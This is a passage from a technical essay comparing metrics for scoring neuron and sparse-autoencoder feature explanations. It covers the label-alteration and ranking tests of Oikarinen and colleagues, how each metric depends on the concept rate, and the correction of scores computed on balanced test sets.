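Correlation can mislead when used to compare features. A neuron whose concept occurs in half of all inputs and raises the activation by a fifth of a standard deviation has a correlation of 0.10. This is higher than the correlation for the rare feature, which has a gap of three standard deviations. An average correlation over many features will therefore depend partly on how rare their concepts are. It could also favour sparse autoencoder latents over neurons with equally good labels, since the latents have no background noise.

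The low correlations in the study of the labelling method LINE, where the best method averaged 0.047, don't by themselves prove that the labels were poor. With yes-or-no labels and a concept rate of 0.1%, a correlation of 0.047 would correspond to a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations, which is a substantial response. This conversion is only a rough guide because the labels in that test were graded similarities.

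### The same dispute in psychology

Psychologists have argued about this property of correlation for decades. They often relate a yes-or-no variable, such as a diagnosis, to a graded one, such as a test score. They can report either the correlation r or the gap d between the two groups' averages, known as Cohen's d. *When Effect Sizes Disagree* (McGrath and Meyer, 2006) derives both formulas for r given above and shows that the choice between r and d can change a study's conclusion.

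In one of their examples, a review of neuropsychological tests found that patients with dementia and healthy people differed by an average of 1.87 standard deviations. If half of the people tested have dementia, that gap corresponds to a correlation of 0.68. If 10% do, the correlation falls to 0.49. In routine screening of people over 65, about 3% of whom have dementia, it is 0.30.

The argument for r is that it reflects how well one variable predicts the other in real life. A rare condition is harder to predict, and most people who test positive for it don't have it. McGrath and Meyer quote a textbook's example of smoking and lung cancer. The correlation is only about 0.10, even though smokers have about 11 times the risk, because most smokers never develop the disease. In the terms used here, "smoker" is a very broad explanation of lung cancer, so a low score is fair.

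The argument for d is that it can be compared across settings where the condition is more or less common. Researchers often recruit equal numbers of patients and healthy people, and r then reflects a mix that doesn't exist in the real population. The correlation can also be small in the general population even when the effect is strong and would matter in a clinic, where the condition is more common.

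McGrath and Meyer conclude that neither measure is always better. They recommend deciding whether the rate matters to the question, and they suggest reporting both measures or adjusting the standard for a large effect. A d of 0.8, which is large by convention, corresponds to an r of 0.37 when the groups are equal in size, 0.17 when one group makes up 5% of the total and 0.08 when it makes up 1%. The same formula gives 0.025 at 0.1%.

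They also point out that r may be unable to reach 1. If the graded variable follows a normal distribution, its correlation with a yes-or-no variable can be at most about 0.8, and only when the two groups are equal in size. The maximum is much lower for rare concepts. Suppose a neuron's activations are normally distributed and an explanation picks out exactly the highest fraction q of them. Its correlation is 0.59 when q is 10%, 0.27 when q is 1% and 0.11 when q is 0.1%. No yes-or-no explanation with the same concept rate could score higher.

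One of their arguments against r is a reason to use it for scoring explanations. A study compared 432 genuine patients with two groups of people who faked symptoms on a personality questionnaire. The average correlation between faking and the questionnaire's indicators of it was 0.39 for the first group and 0.49 for the second, but it rose to 0.54 when the researchers pooled the two groups. The average d for the pooled group was 2.20, which falls between the separate groups' values of 1.98 and 2.39, as one would expect.

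McGrath and Meyer call the rise in r counterintuitive, and it is in a study of fakers, but it is what an evaluator wants for the cat feature. "Black cat" and "cat of another colour" each have a correlation of 0.71 with the feature. Joining them into "cat" should raise the score, because "cat" covers all of the firings. A measure that did not depend on the concept rate could not give "cat" this higher score.

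Sensitivity to the concept rate helps when comparing candidate explanations of one feature, but it is a nuisance when comparing scores across different features. Anyone who publishes a comparison across features should give the concept rate and d beside each correlation.

### Spearman's rank correlation

Spearman's correlation replaces every value in each list with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula. Statisticians like it because ranking keeps a few extreme values from dominating the result. But a rare feature's firings are those few extreme values, so ranking limits their influence too.

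Suppose the cat feature has a little background noise, so that all million activations differ. The cats hold the top 1,000 ranks, and noise determines the order of the other 999,000 images. A cat that activates the feature 40 times as strongly as any other photograph ranks only one place above the next image.

Ranks from 1 to n have a standard deviation of about n/√12, and the average rank of the cats exceeds that of the other photographs by n/2. With yes-or-no labels, the formula for r therefore gives an exact explanation a Spearman correlation of about √(3q(1 − q)). This correlation is 0.87 for a concept present in half of all inputs but only 0.055 for the cats. "Black cat" and "cat or rabbit" both score about 0.039.

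The order is still correct, but the differences are so small that a slight pattern in the background noise can reverse it. If half of the photographs show outdoor scenes, and these rank higher in the noise than the others by an average of 4% of the length of the list, the explanation "outdoors" has a Spearman correlation of 0.069 and beats "cat". If the cats activate the feature at 4 and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, Pearson's correlation is 0.78 for "cat" and about 0.04 for "outdoors".

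A sparse autoencoder latent has no such noise, since most of its activations are exactly zero. If tied values share their average rank, the Spearman correlation of two yes-or-no lists is the phi coefficient, and the problem disappears. It returns if the software gives tied values different ranks, because the zeros are then ordered arbitrarily. This seems to have happened in the simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues, who define ranks as running from 1 to n. Removing half of the positive labels from an exact explanation lowered the Spearman correlation by 0.40 at a firing rate of about 50%, but by only 0.016 at 1% and 0.001 at 0.1%. With shared ranks, the drop at 0.1% would have been 0.29.

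The problem returns with graded labels, even when ties are handled correctly. If a language model gives slightly different scores to thousands of irrelevant inputs, those differences determine most of the label ranks.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists, treated as vectors:

cos = Σ aᵢcᵢ / [√(Σ aᵢ²) × √(Σ cᵢ²)].

Cosine similarity is Pearson's correlation r computed without first subtracting the mean from each list.

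For yes-or-no lists, the numerator of cosine similarity is TP and the denominator is √[(TP + FN)(TP + FP)], so cosine similarity is exactly √(precision × recall). The phi coefficient approaches this value as the concept becomes rarer, because the mean of a rare yes-or-no list is nearly zero and subtracting it changes very little. "Black cat" and "cat or rabbit" each have a cosine similarity of 0.7071.

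Correlation and cosine similarity give different results when a feature's average activation is far from zero. Oikarinen and colleagues showed this on a concept bottleneck model trained on the CUB bird photographs, where they knew the correct concept for every neuron. They scored each neuron against correct and incorrect concepts and measured how consistently each metric ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. They then added 1 to every activation and repeated the test.

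Adding a constant to the activations lowered cosine similarity from 0.8985 to 0.0443. Correlation stayed at 0.8883, and none of the other metrics changed either. The constant doesn't change the order of the activations, so the same top fraction still counts as firing, and it cancels out of any difference between two averages.

For example, adding 1 to every activation of the cat feature gives 2 on photographs of cats and 1 on all others. The cosine similarity of "cat" then drops from 1 to 0.06, while that of "photograph" rises from 0.03 to 0.9995. The activations now point in nearly the same direction as a list of ones, so the explanation that scores best is one that fits almost everything.

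Oikarinen and colleagues consider it a flaw that cosine similarity depends on a neuron's average activation, because that average usually has no functional importance. The next layer adds its own constant, which could absorb any shift in the average. They recommend correlation instead.

The objection is weaker for sparse autoencoder latents, where zero means that the latent is off and nobody would add a constant. For a rare latent, the two measures also give almost the same number. Cosine similarity is then harmless, but it has no advantage over correlation that would justify the risk of using it on features with a nonzero background.

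## Tests of the metrics on altered labels and on features with known concepts

The formulas so far mostly describe features that match their concepts perfectly, but real features seldom do. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore altered the concept labels of more than 5,000 real features and checked whether each metric's score fell. In a second study, they tested which metrics rank a feature's true concept above wrong ones.

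### Deleting and doubling labels

As in the earlier simulations, the missing labels test changes each 1 in the correct labels to a 0 with probability one half, and the extra labels test changes enough randomly chosen 0s to 1s to double the expected number of positives. Both sets of altered labels should score lower than the correct ones.

A metric again counts as detecting the damage if its score falls by more than 0.001, and it passes if it does so for more than 90% of features in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing necessary for a reliable metric but not sufficient.

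Because the metrics have different scales, every score was first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This halves any fall in correlation or cosine similarity, which normally run from −1 to 1. The fall of 0.29 in a rare feature's correlation therefore appears here as about 0.146.

The first tests used simulated features that match their concepts perfectly, at rates of 49.9%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, with 1,000 runs for each rate. The next tests used eight sets of real features.

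| Network and data | Features | Correct concept |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer ViT-B-16, ImageNet | 1,400 output neurons | class, or one of 400 broader classes |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,048 hidden neurons | label with the highest IoU |
| ResNet-18, Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 365 output neurons | class |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 512 hidden neurons | label with the highest IoU |
| Concept bottleneck model, CUB | 112 concept neurons | concept used in training |
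| CLIP image encoder, CUB | 112 linear probes | concept used in training |
| GPT-2 small, web text | 500 output neurons | the token that the neuron predicts |
| GPT-2 XL, web text | 500 output neurons | the token that the neuron predicts |

The next table gives the percentage of features for which each metric detected the damage, averaged over the eight sets for real features and over the five rates for simulated features.

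| Metric | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, simulated | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, simulated | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | yes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | yes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | yes |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2 | 100 | 95.6 | 89.5 | borderline |
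| WPMI | 95.9 | 100 | 58.8 | 100 | borderline |
| Recall | 98.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 100 | 53.7 | 60.0 | no |
| AUC | 95.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 60.0 | no |
| Precision | 45.7 | 0 | 99.8 | 100 | no |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2 | 60.0 | 99.5 | 100 | no |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 60.0 | 100 | 100 | no |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8 | 60.0 | 99.3 | 100 | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 60.0 | 70.4 | 69.7 | no |
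| Spearman correlation | 64.1 | 67.2 | 49.2 | 44.1 | no |

Deleting labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so precision rises for some real features and falls for others. A figure near 50% can therefore arise by chance, and the 45.7% for precision doesn't mean that it can detect narrow explanations of nearly half of all features. For simulated features, precision is exactly 1 before and after the deletion, which gives 0%.

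Weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI) adds up the logarithms of the concept labels over the inputs on which the feature fires, then adds a bonus for concepts that are rare overall. The evaluator chooses the weight of the bonus, and a weight close to zero barely penalizes broad explanations. WPMI detected the extra labels for 99.7% of the ImageNet output neurons but for none of the Places365 or GPT-2 output neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against using WPMI because there is no obvious way to choose the weight for a feature whose concept is unknown.

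### Failures that appear as the concept gets rarer

Averaging over simulated features hides the effect of rarity. The following table shows how far each score fell at each rate and, for each metric that fails, a test it fails. The table omits AUC because it equals balanced accuracy when labels are yes-or-no.

| Metric | Labels | 49.9% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | extra | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
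| Precision | missing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | missing | 0.2495 | 0.0500 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 | 0.0000 |
| Balanced accuracy | extra | 0.4980 | 0.0556 | 0.0051 | 0.0005 | 0.0000 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | missing | 0.1662 | 0.0263 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| Inverse AUC | missing | 0.1662 | 0.0263 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Mean activation difference | missing | 0.2210 | 0.0350 | 0.0033 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
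| Spearman correlation | extra | 0.5672 | 0.0238 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |
| Inverse AUPRC | extra | 0.0010 | 0.4000 | 0.4899 | 0.4984 | 0.4957 |
| Correlation | extra | 0.4777 | 0.1667 | 0.1483 | 0.1465 | 0.1461 |
| F1 | extra | 0.3333 | 0.3334 | 0.3334 | 0.3336 | 0.3333 |
| AUPRC | missing | 0.2505 | 0.4499 | 0.4953 | 0.5003 | 0.4964 |

Precision and recall each fail one test at every rate. Every other metric passes both tests at a rate of 10%, with its score falling by at least 0.02 in each. Spearman correlation fails the extra labels test at 1%, and the remaining failures appear only at 0.1% or below.

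Inverse AUPRC has the opposite problem, because its chance level is the concept rate. If a concept is found in 49.9% of inputs, doubling the number of inputs labeled with it raises that rate to 99.8%. Almost any ranking then scores close to 1, so the altered labels score only 0.001 lower than the originals.

The real features show the same pattern. Each concept in the CUB bird photographs is at least 50 times as common as a single ImageNet class. This table gives the percentage of features for which the metric detected the damage.

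| Metric | Labels | ImageNet output neurons | CUB bottleneck neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | missing | 0 | 87 |
| Balanced accuracy | extra | 24 | 100 |
| AUC | extra | 30 | 100 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | missing | 46 | 100 |
| Inverse AUC | missing | 21 | 100 |
| Mean activation difference | missing | 49 | 95 |
| Spearman correlation | extra | 38 | 91 |
| Precision | missing | 46 | 38 |
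| Recall | extra | 0 | 0 |

On the CUB bottleneck neurons, 13 of the 16 metrics pass both tests. Recall and precision fail, and accuracy narrowly fails. On the ImageNet output neurons, only seven pass. Tests on CUB alone would give little reason to prefer correlation to AUC.

### How much depends on the threshold

Whether a metric fails depends partly on the threshold of 0.001. Balanced accuracy detects the extra labels for 99% of the Places365 output neurons but only 24% of the ImageNet ones. Doubling the labels lowers balanced accuracy by about half the concept rate. For an ImageNet class, the drop is 0.0005, which is below the threshold. If the 365 kinds of scene in Places365 are equally common, the drop for each is about 0.0014, which is above it.

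Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on the ImageNet output neurons with thresholds ten times smaller (0.0001) and ten times larger (0.01). Balanced accuracy detects the extra labels for 99.8% of neurons at 0.0001, where it passes both tests, but for only 4% at 0.01. No other pass or fail result changes across the three thresholds. F1 still detects missing labels for 93% of neurons at 0.01.

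They also suggest a definition that needs no particular threshold. A metric passes if its score always falls by more than some fixed amount, however rare the concept is. F1 passes by this definition, while accuracy and balanced accuracy fail. This is better than the 90% rule, under which balanced accuracy can pass or fail depending on the threshold.

But the definition applies to simulated features without background noise. With noise, even correlation does not meet it. For the noisy neuron in the discussion of correlation, a concept that occurs in one input in a million would give a correlation of about 0.003, and deleting half of the labels would lower it by less than 0.001. That drop is still 29% of the score, so the proportional fall is more useful for noisy features.

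Changing how many labels are altered makes less difference. The researchers tried deleting a quarter or two-thirds of the labels, and increasing their number by a third or tripling it. Larger changes were easier to detect. For example, balanced accuracy detected the extra labels for 9% of the ImageNet neurons when the number of positives grew by a third and for 64% when it tripled. But no metric went from clearly failing to passing both tests. Averaging over 100 random deletions or additions for each neuron, instead of using one, did not change whether metrics passed or failed either.

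### Real classes instead of random labels

In practice, if a neuron fires on one breed of dog, a label that is too broad will probably be "dog", not that breed plus some random photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran another version of the test with WordNet, a database that arranges words into broader and narrower categories. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet class neurons, they replaced the class with the smallest broader category. For each of the 400 neurons that stand for broader classes, they used the largest narrower category.

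They call the results essentially identical to those with random labels, and the pass-or-fail verdicts do match. Correlation detects at least 99.6% of the changes in both directions, and F1 detects 92% of the narrow labels and 99.8% of the broad ones. But the detection rates of some failing metrics differ a lot. Balanced accuracy detects none of the random broad labels but 65% of the WordNet ones, and AUC's rate rises from 17% to 52%.

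The size of the WordNet categories probably explains this. A random superset has twice as many positives as the class, but a WordNet category can contain many ImageNet classes. Each added class lowers balanced accuracy by about 0.0005, so a category with three or more classes is enough to reach the threshold. Balanced accuracy can therefore detect explanations that are several times too broad, but it misses those that are only twice too broad.

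### F1 on the Places365 neurons

F1 passes on average, but it detects the missing labels for only 57% of the Places365 output neurons, the same as IoU. AUPRC detects them for 84%. On their project page, Oikarinen and colleagues say a metric must reach at least 90% in each setting to pass. By that rule, F1, IoU and AUPRC fail, and only correlation and cosine similarity pass.

The likely cause is the cutoff for firing. F1 is 2TP / (A + C), where A is the number of inputs on which the feature counts as firing and C is the number with the concept. Deleting half of the labels halves both TP and C, which gives about 2TP / (2A + C). If A equals C, the score falls by a third. If A is a tenth of C, it falls by only a twelfth, and with so few firings, random variation in which labels are deleted can easily outweigh that drop, so whether the score falls in any one trial is close to chance.

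The recall result suggests that the cutoff was very strict. Recall stays the same only if every labelled image on which the neuron fires keeps its label. This was true of 4.3% of the Places365 output neurons, about what we would expect if each had four or five such images. If the cutoff for F1 was similar, the 57% reflects the cutoff more than the formula.

The test on hidden neurons may be circular. Nobody knows these neurons' true concepts, so Oikarinen and colleagues treated the label with the highest IoU as correct and then used it to test IoU and other metrics. F1, IoU and correlation detected nearly all of the label alterations on these neurons.

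The choice probably made little difference, although it looks unfair. The paper's algebra shows that deleting labels at random lowers expected IoU whenever the labels overlap with the firings at all. Adding labels at random lowers it unless IoU is already below about 0.005, the share of inputs on which these neurons count as firing. IoU would therefore have fallen for almost any reasonable label. The tests on hidden neurons are thus weak evidence about correct explanations, because a mediocre label would also have passed.

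### Ranking the true concept above wrong ones

The second study uses only features whose concepts are known, such as output neurons. It scores every possible pair of feature and candidate concept, more than a million in total. A good metric should give the correct pairs the highest scores.

To measure this, Oikarinen and colleagues ranked all the pairs from one setting in a single list by score and calculated the list's AUPRC, with the correct pairs as the positives. Because AUPRC is also one of the metrics under test, "ranking score" is a clearer name for this use of it. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 concepts, one pair in 1,000 is correct, so random scores would get a ranking score of about 0.001.

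The ten settings include the ImageNet output neurons (with and without the broader classes), the Places365 output neurons, both sets of CUB features and both GPT-2 models. For ImageNet and Places365, the researchers repeated the study with labels predicted by SigLIP, a model that matches images to text.

| Metric | Average ranking score | Passes the label tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | yes |
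| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | yes |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | yes |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | yes |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 0.809 | no |
| Precision | 0.804 | no |
| WPMI | 0.800 | borderline |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.798 | no |
| AUC | 0.765 | no |
| Inverse AUC | 0.757 | no |
| Accuracy | 0.722 | no |
| Mean activation difference | 0.695 | no |
| Inverse AUPRC | 0.690 | borderline |
| Recall | 0.672 | no |
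| Spearman correlation | 0.085 | no |

The metrics that pass the label tests rank highest, which supports the first study. Correlation is also the most consistent, with the best or second-best ranking score in nine of the ten settings. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that no single cutoff suits every neuron, so part of correlation's lead may come from using the raw activations.

The ranking below the top three is less convincing. Precision and inverse balanced accuracy fail the missing labels test, yet they score only 0.010 and 0.005 below F1. Precision scores higher than F1 in several settings, including the CUB bottleneck neurons (0.680 against 0.639) and GPT-2 small (0.966 against 0.957).

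Most of the wrong candidates are unrelated to the correct concept, and nearly any metric can reject an unrelated concept. For a neuron that predicts one token, the wrong candidates are 499 other tokens, none of which is a broader or narrower version of the correct one. Even recall reaches 0.975 on GPT-2 small and 0.995 on GPT-2 XL, higher than F1 on both. The differences between metrics that matter for partly correct explanations appear mainly when some candidates are broader or narrower versions of others.

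The results for the ImageNet neurons show what happens when they do. The first column of figures covers the 1,000 classes alone, and the second covers the same network with the 400 broader classes added to both the neurons and the candidates. Both columns use the dataset's own labels.

| Metric | 1,000 classes | With 400 broader classes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.9998 | 0.940 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.9998 | 0.904 |
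| AUPRC | 0.9989 | 0.884 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.9989 | 0.876 |
| Precision | 0.9989 | 0.859 |
| Accuracy | 0.9989 | 0.786 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9989 | 0.746 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9994 | 0.187 |
| Recall | 0.9989 | 0.083 |

Many metrics have the same ranking score in the first column because they depend only on the number of true positives (TP). Every class has the same number of images, so C is constant, and a fixed cutoff makes A the same for every neuron. Recall is TP / A, precision is TP / C, and F1 is 2TP / (A + C), so with A and C fixed, all three increase only with TP, as do accuracy and balanced accuracy. With the same cutoff, these metrics must therefore rank the pairs in the same order, and this setting cannot show that one is better than another.

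Adding the broader classes makes C vary, and recall falls from 0.9989 to 0.083. For a neuron that detects one breed of dog, the candidate concepts now include "dog" and every broader category, and none of these can have lower recall than the breed. With SigLIP's labels, recall falls less, from 0.864 to 0.576, but still far more than precision or F1 does in the comparison above.

Mean activation difference also does much worse, presumably for the opposite reason. A neuron for dogs in general is about as active on each breed as on dogs as a whole, so labels for single breeds score about as well as the correct label. Precision has a similar weakness, but its performance drops less, perhaps partly because 1,000 of the 1,400 neurons represent single classes and no candidate label is narrower than a single class.

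The order of the metrics changes in the two CUB settings, where concepts are common. Inverse AUC has a ranking score of 0.896 on the bottleneck neurons and 0.375 on the linear probes, while F1 has 0.639 and 0.279. The weakness of inverse AUC with rare concepts matters much less here, which is another sign that the best metric depends on the concept rate.

The study pools the pairs from all neurons into a single list, which also affects the results because scores must then be comparable between neurons. Suppose one neuron's correct concept scores 0.3 and its best wrong concept 0.2, while another neuron's correct concept scores 0.9 and its best wrong concept 0.4. The metric picks the right concept for both neurons, but the pooled list places the second neuron's wrong concept above the first neuron's correct one. This test is fair for comparing features, but stricter than necessary for choosing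 an explanation for one feature.

Oikarinen and colleagues are more confident in the label tests than in the rankings. The concepts of output neurons are known because training fixed them, but these neurons may differ systematically from hidden neurons, which are the ones interpretability researchers usually want to explain.

### Combining metrics that fail

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, passes the tests even though precision and recall each fail on their own. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried taking the harmonic mean of other pairs of metrics. This works when the two metrics fail different tests, because the harmonic mean falls clearly whenever either metric does.

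Balanced accuracy and inverse balanced accuracy are such a pair. In the cat example, their harmonic mean is about 0.857 for both "black cat" and "cat or rabbit", compared with 1 for "cat". "Teapot" still scores about 0.5, although its F1 is 0.

| Harmonic mean of | Passes on simulated features | Ranking score, dataset labels | Ranking score, SigLIP labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC and inverse AUC | yes | 0.898 | 0.655 |
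| Balanced accuracy and inverse balanced accuracy | yes | 0.889 | 0.704 |
| Precision and balanced accuracy | yes | 0.868 | 0.714 |
| Recall and inverse AUC | yes | 0.889 | 0.008 |
| Precision and inverse balanced accuracy | no | 0.861 | 0.647 |
| Recall and AUC | no | 0.708 | 0.613 |
| Precision and recall (F1) | yes | 0.876 | 0.699 |

The ranking scores are for the ImageNet output neurons with the broader classes included. Correlation scores 0.940 and 0.703 in the same two settings. Recall and AUC both fail the extra labels test, so their mean fails it too. Precision and inverse balanced accuracy fail the missing labels test instead.

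The mean of the two balanced accuracies is the most promising of the new combinations. It detected more than 99.8% of the altered labels in both tests on the ImageNet output neurons. On the hidden neurons of ResNet-50, it detected 91% of the missing labels and all of the extra ones. The mean of recall and inverse AUC passes on the simulated features and ranks well with the dataset's labels, but its ranking score with SigLIP's labels is close to zero. This is a reason not to rely on the simulated features alone. The researchers call for a more thorough study before anyone relies on these combinations.

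### Later work

No outside group seems to have rerun the two label tests, but some later studies are relevant. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used a different check on vision models, testing whether a score can be used to distinguish a trained sparse autoencoder from one with random weights. For each human-annotated concept, they searched for the latent or small group of latents that best matched it by F1 or a variant of F1.

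This matching score passed, as did a second score that tests whether the matched latents respond when a single attribute of an image changes. The existing metrics that Klotz and colleagues compared did not reliably separate trained from untrained autoencoders. They also found that larger dictionaries get better matches simply because they offer more latents to choose from, so they subtract the F1 that an untrained autoencoder achieves. The label tests do not show a need for this correction.

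In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) asked how quickly a score settles as the number of inputs grows. In one simulation, the feature fires on 5% of inputs and the concept occurs in 0.1%. Accuracy settled fastest, while inverse AUC and precision (their AUROC and recall) did much worse than the other metrics. This is almost the reverse of what one would want, because accuracy barely distinguishes between concepts at those rates, with every possible concept scoring between 0.949 and 0.951. The label tests could ignore how quickly scores settle because they used very large sets of inputs.

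The most serious criticism of both label tests is that they change only the labels and keep the inputs fixed, so they cannot reveal a test set whose answers can be predicted without the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found this fault in data that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 small. The excerpts that activate a feature are 17 tokens long and centred on its strongest activation, so the peak is on the middle token in 91% of them. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.73 without using the explanation.

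Balanced accuracy has a similar flaw in fuzzing, where a language model sees excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Excerpts on which the feature does not activate have more marked tokens, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 for excerpts on which it does. A rule that only counts marks, and is given the number that the non-activating excerpts get, has a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.

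The flaw is in how the excerpts were cut and marked. When Chen cut excerpts from ordinary text at random positions, a model's predictions had an average correlation with the activations of 0.331 given the real explanation and 0.013 given another feature's explanation. Chen did not find that the flaw had reversed any published ranking, but recommends reporting every score next to the best score that a rule can get on the same inputs without using the explanation.

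## Test sets that contain more positives than real data

The rules that Chen tested exploit the way researchers cut and mark excerpts. The choice of inputs is a more common source of distortion. Most people who evaluate rare features use a test set where the feature fires on a third or half of the inputs, although in ordinary data it may fire on one in a thousand or fewer.

Evaluators collect inputs on which the feature fires (positives) and mix them with a similar number on which it does not (negatives), because judging enough random inputs to find the positives is expensive. Finding 100 firings of the cat feature takes about 100,000 random photographs, and someone has to pay a judge to look at them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that an open language model can judge 100 short texts for each of 100,000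 latents for $588. Judging 100,000 texts per latent would cost $588,000.

### One judge at four firing rates

Suppose a language model reads an explanation and predicts that the feature fires on 95% of the positives and 5% of the negatives. Its recall is then 0.95 and its false positive rate 0.05, whatever share of the test set is positive. Most other scores depend heavily on that share. The table assumes yes-or-no predictions and a feature that is either on or off.

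| Score | 50% positives | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, accuracy, balanced accuracy, AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.019 |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.037 |
| IoU | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.019 |
| AUPRC | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.018 |
| Correlation | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.019 |

Among a million photographs with 1,000 cats, this judge finds 950 of the cats and wrongly flags 49,950 other pictures. In a test set of 1,000 cats and 1,000 other pictures, it wrongly flags only 50.

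The scores in the first row can mislead even though they are constant. At a firing rate of 0.1%, a judge that never predicts firing would have higher accuracy than this one. On a test set that is half positives, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, so it is just as poor at detecting explanations that are too broad.

F1 and correlation have the same problem on such a set, even though they pass the label tests on natural data. The next table shows scores for four explanations of the cat feature, first on all million photographs and then on the 1,000 cats plus 1,000 random pictures of other things. The vague label, from the discussion of balanced accuracy, fits every cat and half of everything else.

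| Explanation | F1, all photographs | F1, half-and-half | Correlation, all photographs | Correlation, half-and-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "black cat" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| "cat or rabbit" | 0.67 | 0.9995 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Vague label | 0.004 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 |

A random draw of 1,000 pictures without cats contains about one rabbit, so "cat or rabbit" loses almost no points. The vague label has an F1 less than a hundredth of that of "black cat" on natural data, but a higher F1 than "black cat" on the half-and-half set. An evaluator who chooses F1 because it penalizes broad explanations loses that benefit by computing it on a balanced set.

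### Converting a balanced result to the natural rate

If the evaluator knows the firing rate π, the correction is simple arithmetic. Leave the positives alone and count each negative

w = [(1 − π) / π] × (number of positives / number of negatives)

times. With equal numbers and π = 0.1%, w is 999. Suppose the judge above sees 100 positives and 100 negatives, which gives 95 true positives, 5 false negatives, 5 false positives and 95 true negatives. After weighting, the false positives become 4,995 and the true negatives 94,905. Precision is then 95 / 5,090 = 0.019 and F1 is 190 / 5,190 = 0.037, as in the table.

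There is a shortcut for precision alone. On the balanced set, the odds that a prediction of firing is right are 19 to 1. Multiplying these odds by π / (1 − π) gives odds of 19 to 999, which is again a precision of 0.019.

The rate has to be measured in the same units the judge evaluates. In the 32-token texts that Paulo and colleagues use, a feature that fires on one token in 1,000 can fire in 3.1% of texts, which raises the judge's precision to 0.38. Real firings cluster, so it is better to count the texts that contain a firing than to calculate the rate from tokens.

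The weight also multiplies the sampling error. If the judge makes one mistake on 100 negatives, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. With full recall and a firing rate of 0.1%, precision could be anywhere from 0.018 to 0.80.

Even if a judge makes no mistakes on the negatives it sees, its true error rate on negatives is still quite uncertain. The next table gives one-sided 95% limits for this case.

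| Negatives tested | Highest plausible false positive rate | Lowest plausible precision at π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 0.002 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.004 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 0.017 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.50 |

To show that precision is at least one half, an evaluator needs to test about 3/π random negatives and find no false positives, where π is the fraction of inputs on which the latent fires. For a latent that fires on one input in 100,000, that means 300,000 negatives. Adding positives to the test set makes recall easier to measure, but it doesn't reduce the number of negatives needed to establish precision.

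### Top-and-random sampling

Using test sets with extra positives became standard with Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. In their method, simulation, GPT-4 guesses a neuron's activations from the explanation, and the guesses are correlated with the real activations. They tested explanations on random text and also on sets that combined random sequences with the ones that activated the neuron most.

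*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a summary of this work, gives a reason for the mixed sets besides the rarity of firings. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so there may be no short explanation of everything a neuron does, but there may still be one for its strongest activations. Scores were more encouraging on the mixed sets than on random text.

On such a set, correlation comes close to measuring recall alone. Take an on-or-off feature and a set that is half positives and half random inputs. If no random input activates the feature or contains the concept, the correlation works out as

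r = √(R / (2 − R)),

where R is recall. False positives don't appear in the formula because the sample contains none. An explanation that misses half of the firings scores 0.58, and one that covers them all scores 1, however many other inputs it would also cover in ordinary data.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran their label tests on this version of correlation, using 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. It detected the missing labels for 87.8% of real features but the extra labels for only 60.3%. Correlation on the full data passes both tests.

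On simulated features, the metric detected the extra labels in 43.6% of runs. The chance of sampling an added label explains this figure, because the score can fall only if the sample contains at least one. That chance is about 93% when the feature fires on 10% of inputs, 22% at 1%, 4% at 0.1% and 0.5% at 0.01%. At 49.9%, the highest rate tested, it is nearly certain. These five chances average 44%.

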